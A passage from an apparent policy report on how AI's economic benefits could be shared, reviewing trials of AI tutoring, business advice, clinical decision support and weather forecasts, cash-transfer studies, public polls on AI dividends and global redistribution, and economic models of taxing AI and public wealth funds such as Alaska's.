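A tool can also widen a gap without hurting anyone. In Sierra Leone, a student with average maths skill at the start had an expected gain of roughly 0.258, and each extra standard deviation of starting skill added 0.195. A student one standard deviation above average would therefore gain about 0.45, and a student one standard deviation below would gain about 0.06. The expected gain reaches zero at about 1.3 standard deviations below average, and roughly a tenth of students start below that point, although a straight line may fit badly that far from the average.

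How much this matters depends on why one thinks the benefits of AI should be shared. Someone who thinks everyone is owed a decent minimum could be fairly happy with the Sierra Leone result, since most weaker students still learned something extra, but an egalitarian would be less happy with it. Neither could be content with the Kenyan result, because the owners who lost money had the least to begin with.

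These findings seem to contradict the studies of customer-support agents and office writers, in which AI helped the weakest workers most. It probably did so because it supplied the skill those workers lacked. A new support agent can send a customer the reply the software suggests, but a Kenyan shopkeeper has to judge the advice, pay for any changes and carry them out, and a student who reads poorly has to read the chatbot's explanation before it can help. AI probably narrows the gaps between people if it does the hard part of a task for them, but it probably widens those gaps if the hard part is using the AI well.

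If so, better design could change who gains. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and computer skills are the main barriers for weaker students, and want to address them in later trials. *The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed* (Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana, 2026) is a registered trial in Tanzania of AI that people can talk to, which might suit those who struggle with text.

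### A second opinion in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years' training see most patients. Its AI Consult tool reads a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with advice if something looks wrong. In an early study by OpenAI and Penda of about 40,000 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, iAfrica reported.

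Fewer errors don't necessarily mean healthier patients, so a second team ran a trial that followed patients afterwards. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no part in running the trial.

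The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or having a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. This comparison is misleading because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic saw 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the other group's. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. They found no sign that the tool worked better for patients of a particular age or sex.

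The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but it can't rule out a small one. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting a modest change in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A tool like this might also do most of its good in rare, serious cases, which hardly change an average over thousands of patients with coughs and fevers. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she says she would otherwise have missed.

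The tool improved clinicians' notes and treatment plans, but clinicians often didn't follow its advice. A panel of doctors reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate, or mostly so, in 92% of them. Clinicians followed it fully in only about a fifth of cases, and the panel thought 72% of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. A better model would not have helped much in those cases unless it also made clinicians more willing to follow its advice.

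Penda may also have been a hard place to show an improvement. It already audits its clinicians and gives them regular feedback, so the same tool might achieve more in a weaker clinic. But a weaker clinic might lack the computers, electronic records or drugs needed to act on the tool's advice.

### Monsoon forecasts in India

In 2025 the Indian government sent monsoon forecasts by text message to 38 million farmers, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. This is by far the largest service described here. The forecasts combined AI weather models with historical rainfall data. They correctly predicted an unusual dry spell after the rains began, but their accuracy and reach don't show how much farmers gained.

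The best evidence on that comes from an earlier trial with a different forecast. In *The value of forecasts*, Burlig, Jina and colleagues randomly divided 250 villages in Telangana into three groups, which received a forecast, crop insurance or neither. The forecast came from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and gave farmers about 40 days' notice of when the monsoon would arrive. J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* reports that the forecast group had 497 households and that the trial's partners included the Gates Foundation, the British government and the World Bank.

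Farmers changed their plans when the forecast differed from what they expected. Those who learned that the rains would come later than they had thought planted less land and spent less on some supplies. Farmers who had already guessed the date correctly had little reason to change anything, so the forecast was most useful to those who had guessed wrong.

The University of Chicago says that early forecasts nearly doubled farmers' annual incomes. That would be a surprisingly large gain from a text message, and it would be unwise to expect the same for the 38 million farmers, because the AI forecast used different methods and farmers outside Telangana grow different crops in different conditions. The evidence that forecasts change planting is much more convincing.

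Wrong forecasts can also harm farmers. In *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment*, the Indian plant scientist Arun Shanker warns that farmers who sow too early on bad advice may lose their seedlings and have to pay to sow again. The Potsdam forecast would have been right in about 73% of the past 50 years, so farmers who always followed it would have been misled about one year in four. A single bad year could hurt a family with no savings more than several good years helped it.

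### Cash in the United States and Kenya

An AI dividend would give people money and let them decide what they need. The most relevant American trial is by OpenResearch, a non-profit that OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman helped fund. From late 2020, it gave 1,000 randomly chosen low-income adults in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000, also chosen at random, received $50 a month. The $1,000 payments raised the average recipient's household income by about 40%.

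In 2024 the economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported that the payments reduced the share of recipients in the labour market by two percentage points and cut recipients' work by about 1.3 hours a week. For each dollar of the transfer, household income from other sources fell by at least 21 cents. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure. The researchers found no improvement in job quality, though some younger recipients may have gone back to education.

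Recipients spent about $310 more a month, with the largest increases in food, rent and transport. They also gave more to friends and relatives. Stress and hunger fell in the first year, but the improvement faded, and neither surveys nor blood tests showed better physical health. Recipients used more hospital and dental care. Three years may be too short for such care to improve blood test results, but these findings don't support the hope that $1,000 a month would quickly make poor Americans healthier.

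The payments in Kenya were much smaller in dollars but much larger relative to what people had. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor people, began a trial there in 2017 and 2018 with economists including Abhijit Banerjee and Tavneet Suri. They randomly divided 295 villages into four groups. Adults in 44 villages were to get about $22.50 a month for 12 years. Adults in 80 villages got the same monthly amount for two years, and adults in 71 villages got about $500 at once. The other 100 villages received nothing.

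After about two years, people who received cash were not working less overall, but many had moved from wage labour to running their own businesses. The lump sums and the 12-year payments led to more new businesses than the two-year payments did. The two-year and 12-year groups, both paid monthly, had received the same amount by then and differed only in what they expected to receive later. People who could count on ten more years of income were better able to take a risk. Some of them also created their own lump sums by pooling their payments in savings clubs, whose members took turns receiving the whole pot.

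During the first months of the pandemic, recipients were 5 to 11 percentage points less likely than other villagers to report hunger, and fewer had someone ill at home. The effect on health was far larger in another GiveDirectly trial in Kenya, which gave more than 10,000 poor households about $1,000 each. Infant deaths fell by nearly half, partly because mothers could reach a hospital and rest from hard work around the birth. Cash did more for health there than in Texas and Illinois, probably because poverty had kept people from getting even basic care.

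Sharing 1% of a $100 trillion AI windfall would give each person $125 a year, a little under half of what GiveDirectly pays each adult and about 1% of what OpenResearch paid. A dividend of that size could make a real difference in a Kenyan village but would make little difference to most Americans.

### Giving tools compared with giving money

AI services look extraordinarily cheap next to these payments, but the trials measured different benefits and counted different costs.

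| Programme | Cost per person | Main result | Cost per unit of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tutoring in Nigeria (De Simone and colleagues) | $48 | 0.24 standard deviations in English | $20 for each 0.1 standard deviation |
| AI Consult in Kenya (Agweyu and colleagues) | $0.04 per patient for the model | Perhaps 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, possibly none | $8 per failure avoided, if the estimate is right |
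| Business adviser in Kenya (Otis and colleagues) | A few dollars | No clear average gain | None, because the average gain may be zero |
| OpenResearch cash in the United States | $36,000 over three years | $310 a month more spending, slightly less work, no lasting health gain | No single measure |
| GiveDirectly monthly cash in Kenya | About $270 a year | Less hunger, more self-employment | No single measure |

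The four cents at Penda cover only the model, not the computers, the record system, the clinician or the work of building the tool. Agweyu and colleagues found that spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, so the savings may have covered the tool's running costs. The tutoring programme's cost of $48 a pupil also depended on the schools already having computer labs. In the village without electricity, somebody would first have to pay for power, which would make the cost per student far higher.

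If a charity gives a Nigerian family $48, the family gets roughly $48 worth of whatever it most needs. Spending that money on tutoring is better only if the tutoring is worth more to the family. De Simone and colleagues estimate that better English would raise each student's wages by 14%, which comes to at least $7,767 over a working life, or about 160 times the cost of the tutoring. They assume that the gains from a six-week course last for 40 years. Still, even if the true benefit were a tenth as large, the course would return about 16 times its cost. The family should prefer the cash only if the students forget most of what they learned, or if the family urgently needs money for food or medicine.

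People can spend cash on whatever they lack. The weaker Kenyan shopkeepers might have used a few hundred dollars to buy stock, and it is hard to see how unconditional money could have cut their profits as the advice did. Cash also reaches people who can't read or have no use for a chatbot, provided there is a way to pay them.

But individuals can't buy some useful things with small payments. Suppose a monsoon forecast costs ten cents per farmer to make and send. For 38 million farmers, that is $3.8 million, enough to run a good forecasting service. If the same money were handed out as cash, each farmer would get ten cents. India's government treated the forecast as a public good. The agriculture ministry paid to send the 2024 forecasts to more than nine million farmers, according to PxD's *Digital delivery of weather forecasts to millions of farmers*.

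The case for AI services is therefore strongest where one service can help many people at almost no extra cost and requires little of them. The case for cash is strongest where people need different things, or lack the basics that would make an AI service useful. None of these trials gave one group an AI service and another group the service's full cost in cash, which would be the fairest test. Without such a trial, claims that AI services do more good per dollar than cash depend heavily on assumptions about how long the benefits last.

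### Whole economies, stronger models and payments for life

A trial compares people who get something with people who don't, so it can miss effects that both groups share. If the successful Kenyan shopkeepers took their new customers from shops outside the trial, giving everyone the adviser would add much less to the country's income than the 15% suggests. Better English may also raise wages less once every applicant has it.

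Researchers can sometimes measure these wider effects by varying how much money different areas receive. The GiveDirectly trial with $1,000 payments did this across 653 Kenyan villages. Dennis Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar given out increased local economic activity by about $2.50, while prices rose by only about 0.1%. Neighbours who had received nothing also gained, because recipients bought more from them. But that money came from donors abroad, whereas a country that taxed its own citizens to pay a dividend would reduce spending in some places while increasing it in others.

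The age of the models is a harder problem. The Kenyan owners used GPT-4 in 2023, and GPT-4o was already a year old when the Nairobi trial began. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro before the trial finished. Stronger models would probably give better advice, and they might detect when a shopkeeper had misunderstood it. But the trials also found obstacles that a stronger model might not remove, such as clinicians who ignored good warnings and students who couldn't read well. A system that treated patients without a clinician would remove the first obstacle but introduce new risks, and these trials don't show how it would perform.

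The cash trials also can't show what people would do with an income for life. The American recipients knew that their payments would end after three years, so few could sensibly give up a career. A permanent payment might reduce work more, or it might encourage people to train for better jobs, as the promise of 12 years of payments encouraged Kenyans to start businesses. Even the Kenyan payments end around 2030, when many of the recipients will still be of working age. Both trials also took place in economies where people could still find work. If advanced AI took over most paid jobs, the main worry about a dividend would be whether it could replace people's wages, rather than whether it discouraged them from working, and $1,000 a month is less than most American workers earn.

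## Surveys of what the public and experts want

In a democracy, an AI dividend or a public stake in AI companies would need voters' support. In June 2026, 69% of Americans in one poll supported requiring AI companies to give half their stock to the public. In another poll a few days earlier, only 19% wanted the government to own part of these companies.

### Ownership, taxes and dividends in the United States

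The higher figure comes from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), in which the polling company asked 1,690 adults whether they supported or opposed a bill that would make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". Verasight told a random half of them that the plan was Senator Bernie Sanders's. Support was 64% in that half and 69% in the other, a difference small enough to be chance. Only 21% of those who weren't told supported the plan strongly. In the same group, 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans were in favour, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

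The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,549 adult citizens, "Should the U.S. government own part of AI companies?" 19% said yes, 51% said no and 30% weren't sure. Verasight didn't offer "not sure" as an answer, but that can't explain the whole difference, because support would have been only 49% even if everyone who was unsure had said yes. The wording probably explains much of the rest. A fund that the American public owns sounds to respondents as if it belongs partly to them, while "the U.S. government" may bring to mind politicians they dislike.

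Neither pollster mentioned any drawbacks. Existing shareholders, including people saving for retirement, could lose much of what they own. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) warns that public ownership would also give the government a reason to weaken regulation and suppress competition, because the fund would grow with the companies' value. Some supporters might change their minds if they heard about these drawbacks.

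Taxes on AI divide people less sharply. When The Economist/YouGov asked, "Do you favor or oppose taxing the use of AI?", 40% were in favour, 28% opposed and 32% unsure. A tax on use could fall on ordinary users, which may have put some people off.

In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), 1,000 adults read a list of seven policies and ticked those they would ask state or federal policymakers to adopt. The most popular, at 39.9%, was a tax on AI companies and data centres to pay a dividend to all Americans. Free retraining got 37.3%, easier access to unemployment benefits 36.3% and an end to tax breaks for data centres 35.9%. The margin of error was 3.1 points, so the order of these four may be due to chance. The 60% who didn't tick the dividend didn't necessarily oppose it.

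CSAIP, a group that wants all Americans to share in AI's gains, surveyed 56,000 people on 79 economic policies (*What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy*, 2026). Respondents read short arguments for and against a policy and then had to choose a side. A majority supported 61 of the policies, and at least 70% supported each of the top 12. Job and training policies did much better than taxes, income support or public ownership.

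Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI, 31 won a majority, which implies that 30 of the 31 that didn't mention it also won one. Americans therefore seem to prefer familiar kinds of economic help to policies designed for AI. CSAIP warns that a popular policy may not be an effective one. Retraining, for example, would do little for workers if AI took over most of the jobs they could retrain for.

### Whether people expect to gain

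In May 2026, 62.7% of 1,000 American adults agreed that AI mainly benefits wealthy investors and big corporations rather than ordinary Americans, according to Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026). People tend to agree with statements in polls, so a neutral question might have produced a lower figure.

Answers to other questions were more mixed. In Verasight's June survey, half of the respondents agreed that AI had made their daily lives easier, but 41% thought it was having a positive impact on society. 12% said AI companies had improved their finances, 25% said the companies had made their finances worse, and 63% saw no effect. RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (2026) describes an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 adult citizens about how AI will affect their own lives. The most common answer, at 28%, was "somewhat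 positive", but 19% expected a somewhat negative effect and 16% a very negative one.

These answers are better evidence of whether people feel they are benefiting from AI than of whether they are, because people are imperfect judges of what they have gained. A translator who loses a client to AI knows what happened, but a shopper who pays a little less because a warehouse uses AI probably doesn't.

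### What experts expected

AI experts were also doubtful about the technology's benefits, at least in 2024, when the UN asked more than 120 experts from 38 countries how the AI of the time would affect the Sustainable Development Goals, which are targets for 2030 on poverty, hunger, health and other issues. According to Aspen Digital's *Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2025), most saw no major progress from AI and expected none soon. Among experts from low- and lower-middle-income countries, 42% thought AI would never have an impact. The experts thought health and education were most likely to benefit within three years.

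This was a small group. If 50 of the experts came from those poorer countries, 42% would be only 21 people. "Never" also looks too pessimistic now that students in Nigeria and Sierra Leone have learned more with chatbots, although better test scores in a few schools don't amount to national progress.

Those experts' predictions don't show what they wanted. On priorities, experts and the public largely agree. When Ipsos polled 20,000 adults in 28 countries in 2021, ending hunger and poverty were among their top priorities, and a separate survey of 366 sustainability experts from 66 countries had similar results. Yet Aspen Digital found that only 3.6% of 13,592 AI projects aimed at the goals were about hunger, compared with about 25% for health. The count doesn't show how much money each project received, and hungry people may need income and peace more than they need AI.

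### Sharing at home and sharing abroad

The American survey questions about funds and dividends were about benefits for Americans. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, argues that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so "the wealth it generates must benefit humanity". But the American public would own his proposed fund, and people in other countries would have no stake in it.

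The best evidence on sharing across borders comes from surveys about climate policy and taxes. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, questioned 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain. They described a scheme that would cap global carbon emissions, sell permits to polluting firms and use the money to pay every adult on Earth the same basic income. The average person in these five countries would lose money, and the researchers told respondents how much. For comparison, they described a national scheme that would tax top incomes and pay cash to all adults in the respondent's own country.

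Support for the global and national schemes was almost equal when people answered a yes-or-no question. Among Americans, 54% supported the global scheme and 56% the national one. Among Europeans, 76% supported the global scheme and 73% the national one.

People may exaggerate their generosity, so Fabre and colleagues tested whether the support was sincere. They used a list experiment, in which respondents say only how many policies on a list they support, which keeps their view of any single policy private. Suppose people who see three policies support 1.50 on average, and a similar group who see the same three plus the global scheme support 2.04. The difference of 0.54 implies that about 54% support the scheme. Fabre and colleagues found no significant sign that people had overstated their support when asked directly.

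The researchers also asked people to sign a petition and told them the head of state's office would receive the results. Support for the global scheme barely changed in the United States and fell by seven points in Europe, to 69%. Finally, respondents chose between pairs of invented political programmes. Adding the scheme to a progressive candidate's programme didn't significantly reduce support for the candidate, and may have raised it by up to 11 points in France.

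These tests make it unlikely that people were simply trying to look good, but they don't show that the support would survive a real political fight. *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) recounts that, in the same project, a fictitious negative media campaign cut support by 11 points. A drop of that size would leave a clear majority in Europe but only 43% in the United States. When people explained their views in their own words, they cared more about the scheme's effect on the climate and its international nature than about global poverty. An AI dividend for the world's poor would do nothing for the climate, so it might be less popular.

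Fabre's later survey covered 12,001 people in 11 high-income countries, including Japan, Russia and Saudi Arabia. Of those who weren't indifferent, 74% accepted a wealth tax that would send 30% of its revenue to low-income countries. The share fell only to 68% if some countries stayed out. Fabre also tested whether people support such policies only because they expect them never to happen. He told a random half of respondents about real steps towards international transfers, such as a planned charge on shipping. They became more likely to expect large transfers, and their support rose slightly.

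Americans are much less generous when the money comes from their own government's budget. In a June 2026 poll of 1,568 adult citizens by The Economist/YouGov (2026), only 26% wanted to increase federal spending on foreign aid and 43% wanted to cut it, while 63% wanted to spend more on education. Fabre and colleagues found majorities willing to raise aid, but only on conditions such as the money being well spent and other rich countries also giving more.

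Support for global sharing nearly matches support for national sharing when people judge a worldwide scheme by itself, but it falls behind when they divide up a budget. When Fabre asked people to split the revenue from a global wealth tax among five uses, they gave an average of 17.5% to public services in low-income countries, a little less than an equal fifth. None of these surveys covered AI, but they suggest that a fund to which many countries contribute would win more public support than an American tax that pays for clinics in Malawi.

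### Missing costs and missing opinions

Support often falls when people learn what a policy would cost. Fabre and colleagues also analysed a 2021 survey of 40,680 people in 20 countries. One question was about dividing a global carbon budget among countries, and another about a global carbon tax that would fund a basic income for everyone. The two policies could have the same effect on people's incomes, but only the tax question stated the amounts, and the tax was much less popular in rich countries. The stated costs may not explain the whole difference, because some people may have thought the budget's fixed limit would cut emissions more reliably.

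A loaded choice can push answers the other way. In a poll reported by Gizmodo, Americans chose between helping workers who lose their jobs to AI and giving tech companies incentives, "even if it allows tech companies to profit while eliminating jobs". Nearly 60% chose helping the workers. The result might have been different if the question had described the second option as cheaper medicines and faster growth.

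Leaving out indifferent respondents also makes a policy look more popular. In rich countries, 64% of all respondents supported the global carbon budget, or 84% when indifferent respondents are excluded. CNRS News, which published a chart of the results by country, gives only percentages that exclude them.

Many people know too little about AI policy to have a firm view. In Verasight's June survey, 24% said they never use AI tools. Asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a model's safety, 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. The same respondents didn't have that option on the stock transfer question. If a third of them had no real view and chose "support" because it seemed agreeable, only 36% truly supported the plan and 31% opposed it. This assumption is pessimistic, but about a third of respondents were also unsure in the Economist/YouGov poll,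 which included that option.

### What popularity can show about a moral claim

A majority can be wrong about what people owe each other. 69% support for the stock transfer doesn't prove that Americans have a claim to half of the AI companies, just as 51% opposition to government ownership doesn't prove that they lack one. American polls also leave out most of the people a universal claim covers. A farmer in Malawi still has her claim to a decent minimum even if voters in Ohio would rather spend the money on schools.

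Still, opinion matters to some objections to sharing. One objection is that a strong duty to help strangers demands too much. Fabre let people design a worldwide redistribution of income, and nearly half chose one that would leave them poorer, while fewer than a tenth chose one that would leave them richer. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that many people don't think losing some income is unreasonable. David Miller objects that global equality would leave nations unable to decide their own future. His objection has little force against sharing that a nation's own voters choose.

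Most of Fabre's respondents agreed that "helping countries in need is the right thing to do", but only a minority thought that rich countries had a historical responsibility to help or would gain from helping in the long run. These views are much closer to the argument from beneficence than to the argument that rich countries profit from unfair global rules, so a campaign for sharing AI's benefits would probably persuade more people by talking about sick children than about unfair trade rules.

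Even a public that supports global sharing may not put much pressure on its government to do it. Fabre's survey first asked people to write about their concerns, before they could guess its topic. The cost of living came up most, and almost nobody named global inequality as a neglected issue. People also underestimated how many of their compatriots supported the global climate scheme, by 16 points in the median case. A politician who makes the same mistake could leave global sharing out of her programme even though most of her voters would accept it.

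## Economic models and existing public funds

Governments in rich countries raise much of their money by taxing work. If AI took over many jobs, and the pay for those jobs went to the owners of data centres, tax revenue would fall just as more people needed help. Economists have begun to work out what a government could tax or own in that case. Alaska and Norway have shared out oil wealth for decades, and their experience shows how well such arrangements survive politically.

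### When income moves from wages to capital

In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) start from a simple model of production. Machines, including chips and robots, do the physical work, and people or AI direct them. Income therefore goes to the owners of machines, to workers and to the owners of AI software.

The ability to work is spread fairly evenly because everyone has one brain, but capital is spread less evenly because people can accumulate and inherit any amount of it. When income shifts from wages to shares, it therefore goes to far fewer people. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Growiec and colleagues cite US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded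 shares.

How far income shifts from labour to capital depends on whether AI can do every essential task. Suppose software can run a clinic except for the injections, which a nurse must give. As the software gets cheaper, clinics spend more of their money on nurses, and nurses' pay rises with the economy. In the model, workers keep a stable share of income in the long run even though machines do most tasks. If robots can give the injections too, labour's share falls towards zero.

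More surprisingly, the share that goes to AI software also falls towards zero. Copying a program costs almost nothing, but each copy needs a chip to run on, so chips and robots become the scarce inputs and their owners collect the income. This result assumes that each input earns roughly what it adds to production, but a company with the only model of its kind could charge much more.

### What poor countries could lose

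*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) explains why AI could reverse poor countries' gains from trade. Those countries mostly sell cheap labour and natural resources. If AI reduces world demand for either, the price of what they sell falls relative to the price of what they buy.

In their model, world output per worker is *k* to the power *α*, where *k* is the amount of capital per worker and *α* is capital's share of income. Workers get the remaining share, 1 − *α*. A technology that replaces labour with capital raises *α*. Suppose *k* is 2 and *α* rises from 0.3 to 0.4. Output rises by about 7%, but wages fall by about 8%, because the drop in workers' share outweighs the growth in output. A country that owns no capital and earns its income by sewing clothes for export would lose about 8% of that income while the world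 as a whole got richer.

With five units of capital per worker instead of two, the same change would raise wages slightly. Workers also do better over time in this model, because higher returns encourage people to build more capital, which makes labour more productive. If capital and labour are the only inputs, workers normally end up better off in the long run, but they can lose permanently if a third input, such as land, is scarce and its owners take the gains. So the model shows how AI could make a whole country poorer, but it doesn't show that this is likely, and Korinek and Stiglitz stress how uncertain AI's effects are.

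Within a country, a government can tax the winners and compensate the losers. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this between countries, and that governments would be reluctant to create one because they look after their own citizens first.

### Taxes on profits, capital and AI use

Growiec and colleagues write a country's disposable income as a sum:

Disposable income = capital income after tax + wages after tax + income from AI services after tax + equal payments to everyone.

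They leave out capital income and AI income that go to foreign owners. A policy can then change a tax rate, the equal payment, or who initially receives the capital income.

A profit tax takes a share of what a company has left after its costs. A capital tax takes a share of what machines earn for their owners, and a government could apply it only to chips or robots. A token tax is a charge on the use of AI. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a government could tax every million tokens as it taxes each litre of petrol.

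Growiec and colleagues think the token tax could reduce inequality more than a capital tax in the short run, because AI ownership is so concentrated. They expect its effect to vanish later, as AI software becomes abundant and earns a shrinking share of income. If a few companies kept the power to charge high prices, the tax would stay useful for longer.

Users would probably pay part of a token tax. A 10% charge could add a cent to the ten-cent consultation with the hypothetical AI doctor. In *The future of tax policy*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) propose distinguishing AI services that people consume from AI that businesses use to make other things. Taxing the second kind is like taxing tractors, which discourages farmers from buying them and makes food more expensive.

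*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) argues that a general consumption tax may become the main source of revenue once AI displaces labour. A consumption tax with a constant rate doesn't discourage saving, but it takes a larger share of income from the poor, who spend most of what they have. Returning the revenue in equal payments to everyone can more than offset this. For example, if one person spends $10,000 a year and another spends $100,000, a 10% tax raises $11,000. If each receives half of that, the poorer person pays $1,000 and gets $5,500 back.

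Korinek and Lockwood think even this tax could fail if autonomous AI systems eventually used a large part of the economy's output to build more of themselves. Human consumption would then be too small a part of the economy to tax. They would tax the AI systems directly and treat the problem like managing a fishery, where a large catch today leaves fewer fish to breed. The right rate depends on how much people care about the future.

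A government could also tax land and energy, which AI needs and companies can't easily hide. But natural resources still account for too small a share of income for these taxes to raise much.

### Basic income and basic capital

Universal basic income is a regular, equal payment to everyone. Growiec and colleagues call it neutral for inequality by itself, because adding the same amount to every income leaves the gaps between people unchanged. That is an odd way to judge it, because it ignores how large the payment is relative to each person's income. If one person has $10,000 and another has $90,000, a payment of $10,000 to each leaves the gap at $80,000 but doubles the poorer person's income. Growiec and colleagues are right that the effect also depends on who pays for it.

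Universal basic capital gives everyone a stake in productive assets. If ten people live in a fully automated economy, one of them might own all the machines and earn $1 million a year. A 50% tax on that income, paid out equally to all ten, gives each of the other nine $50,000 and leaves the owner with $550,000. Dividing half the shares in the machines equally among all ten produces the same incomes.

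If the machines' earnings double, the nine shareholders' incomes double to $100,000 without any new decision. People on a basic income get more only if the law ties their payment to capital income, and the owner has a strong incentive to lobby against such a law. Growiec and colleagues also expect owners to move or hide capital to avoid the tax.

These are their long-run results for an economy in which AI does all essential work.

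| Policy | Changes who owns capital? | Reduces income inequality? |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic capital | Yes | Yes |
| Tax on capital or compute, paid out as basic income | No | Yes |
| Sale of permits to build chips and robots, paid out as basic income | No | Yes |
| Tax on land or energy, paid out as basic income | No | Yes, but less reliably |
| Tax on consumption, paid out as basic income | No | Yes, but less |
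| Token tax, paid out as basic income | No | No |

Basic capital works only if people can't sell it. In the early 1990s, Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many people who needed money sold theirs cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. But a stake that people can't sell is less useful in an emergency, when a family might prefer cash.

Stakes in AI companies also work as insurance against losing jobs to AI. If AI takes the jobs, the shares should be worth a lot. If AI disappoints, the shares will be worth little, but people will still have their jobs. A fixed basic income doesn't adjust in this way. In an economy that grows by 10% a year, a payment that starts at 20% of the average income would fall to less than 8% of it after ten years unless politicians raised it.

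In a typical public wealth fund, the public owns the shares together, but each person has to rely on the government to pay out the returns.

### Why the right tax changes as AI improves

The best tax may also depend on how good AI has become. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which people build AI. Some workers, such as translators and routine coders, compete with it. Others, such as machine-learning engineers, are needed to make it. Teachers, nurses and similar workers neither compete with AI nor help make it, and their wages rise in line with the economy.

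An employer will pay a translator no more than the price of AI that does the same work. With competition, that price equals the cost of making the AI, which in the simplest version of the model is just engineers' pay. If one engineer can make enough AI to replace *A* translators, an engineer's wage must be *A* times a translator's.

Suppose there are as many translators as engineers, both groups matter equally in the rest of the economy, and each person earns $40,000 when AI first becomes good enough to compete. By the model's formulas, an engineer then earns $40,000 multiplied by the square root of *A*, and a translator earns $40,000 divided by the square root of *A*.

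| AI's productivity (*A*) | Translator's wage | Engineer's wage | Tax on engineers that restores translators to $40,000 | Tax on engineers that makes incomes equal again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $40,000 | $40,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | $20,000 | $80,000 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 16 | $10,000 | $160,000 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | $4,000 | $400,000 | 9% | 49.5% |

The tax needed to protect translators from loss rises to 25% and then falls, because engineers' incomes eventually grow much faster than translators' losses. The tax needed to split the gains equally between the two groups keeps rising. So as AI improves, a government that promises only a minimum can eventually cut the tax, while one that promises equal gains has to keep raising it. David Miller and the egalitarians disagree over this same choice between a minimum and equality.

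With perfect competition, a tax on AI companies' extra profit would raise nothing in this model, because they wouldn't make any. If one company has a monopoly, it restricts the supply of AI to keep the price up, which slows the fall in translators' wages but also makes the economy smaller. At first the monopolist's profit is too small to cover what translators lose. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, which makes the same assumptions as the example above, a profit tax can cover the loss by itself only when *A* reaches about 5.9, so a government that relied on profit taxes alone would start compensating people too late.

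Jackson and Kanik say that the tax on engineers could equally fall on the owners of chips, land, energy or data. That version is probably closer to today's industry, which spends much of its money on equipment. They also find that retraining translators as engineers doesn't change the ratio between the two wages, though more people earn the higher one.

The model leaves out several things that would matter in practice. It assumes that people work the same amount however heavily the government taxes them, and that displaced workers always find another job at lower pay. It also has only one government, but in reality Kenya can't tax an engineer in San Francisco to compensate a translator in Nairobi.

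### Alaska and Norway

In 1976, Alaskan voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties into a Permanent Fund. Politicians can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal dividend each year. By 2025 the fund was worth more than $80 billion.

A formula in state law originally linked the dividend to the fund's earnings. But Alaska has no state income or sales tax, and when oil revenue collapsed in the mid-2010s, the government needed those earnings for schools and other services. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that legislators must approve the payment annually, like any other spending. A 2018 law limits withdrawals to about 5% of the fund's average value, but it doesn't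 set how much of that goes to residents. They received $3,284 each in 2022, including a payment towards energy costs, and $1,000 in 2025.

So the dividend can shrink while the fund grows. Alaskans have no individual shares in the fund, so their position is much like that of people on the basic income that Growiec and colleagues worry about. Still, the dividend has survived for more than 40 years and given residents a reason to defend the fund. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% of voters opposed using part of the earnings to balance the state budget.

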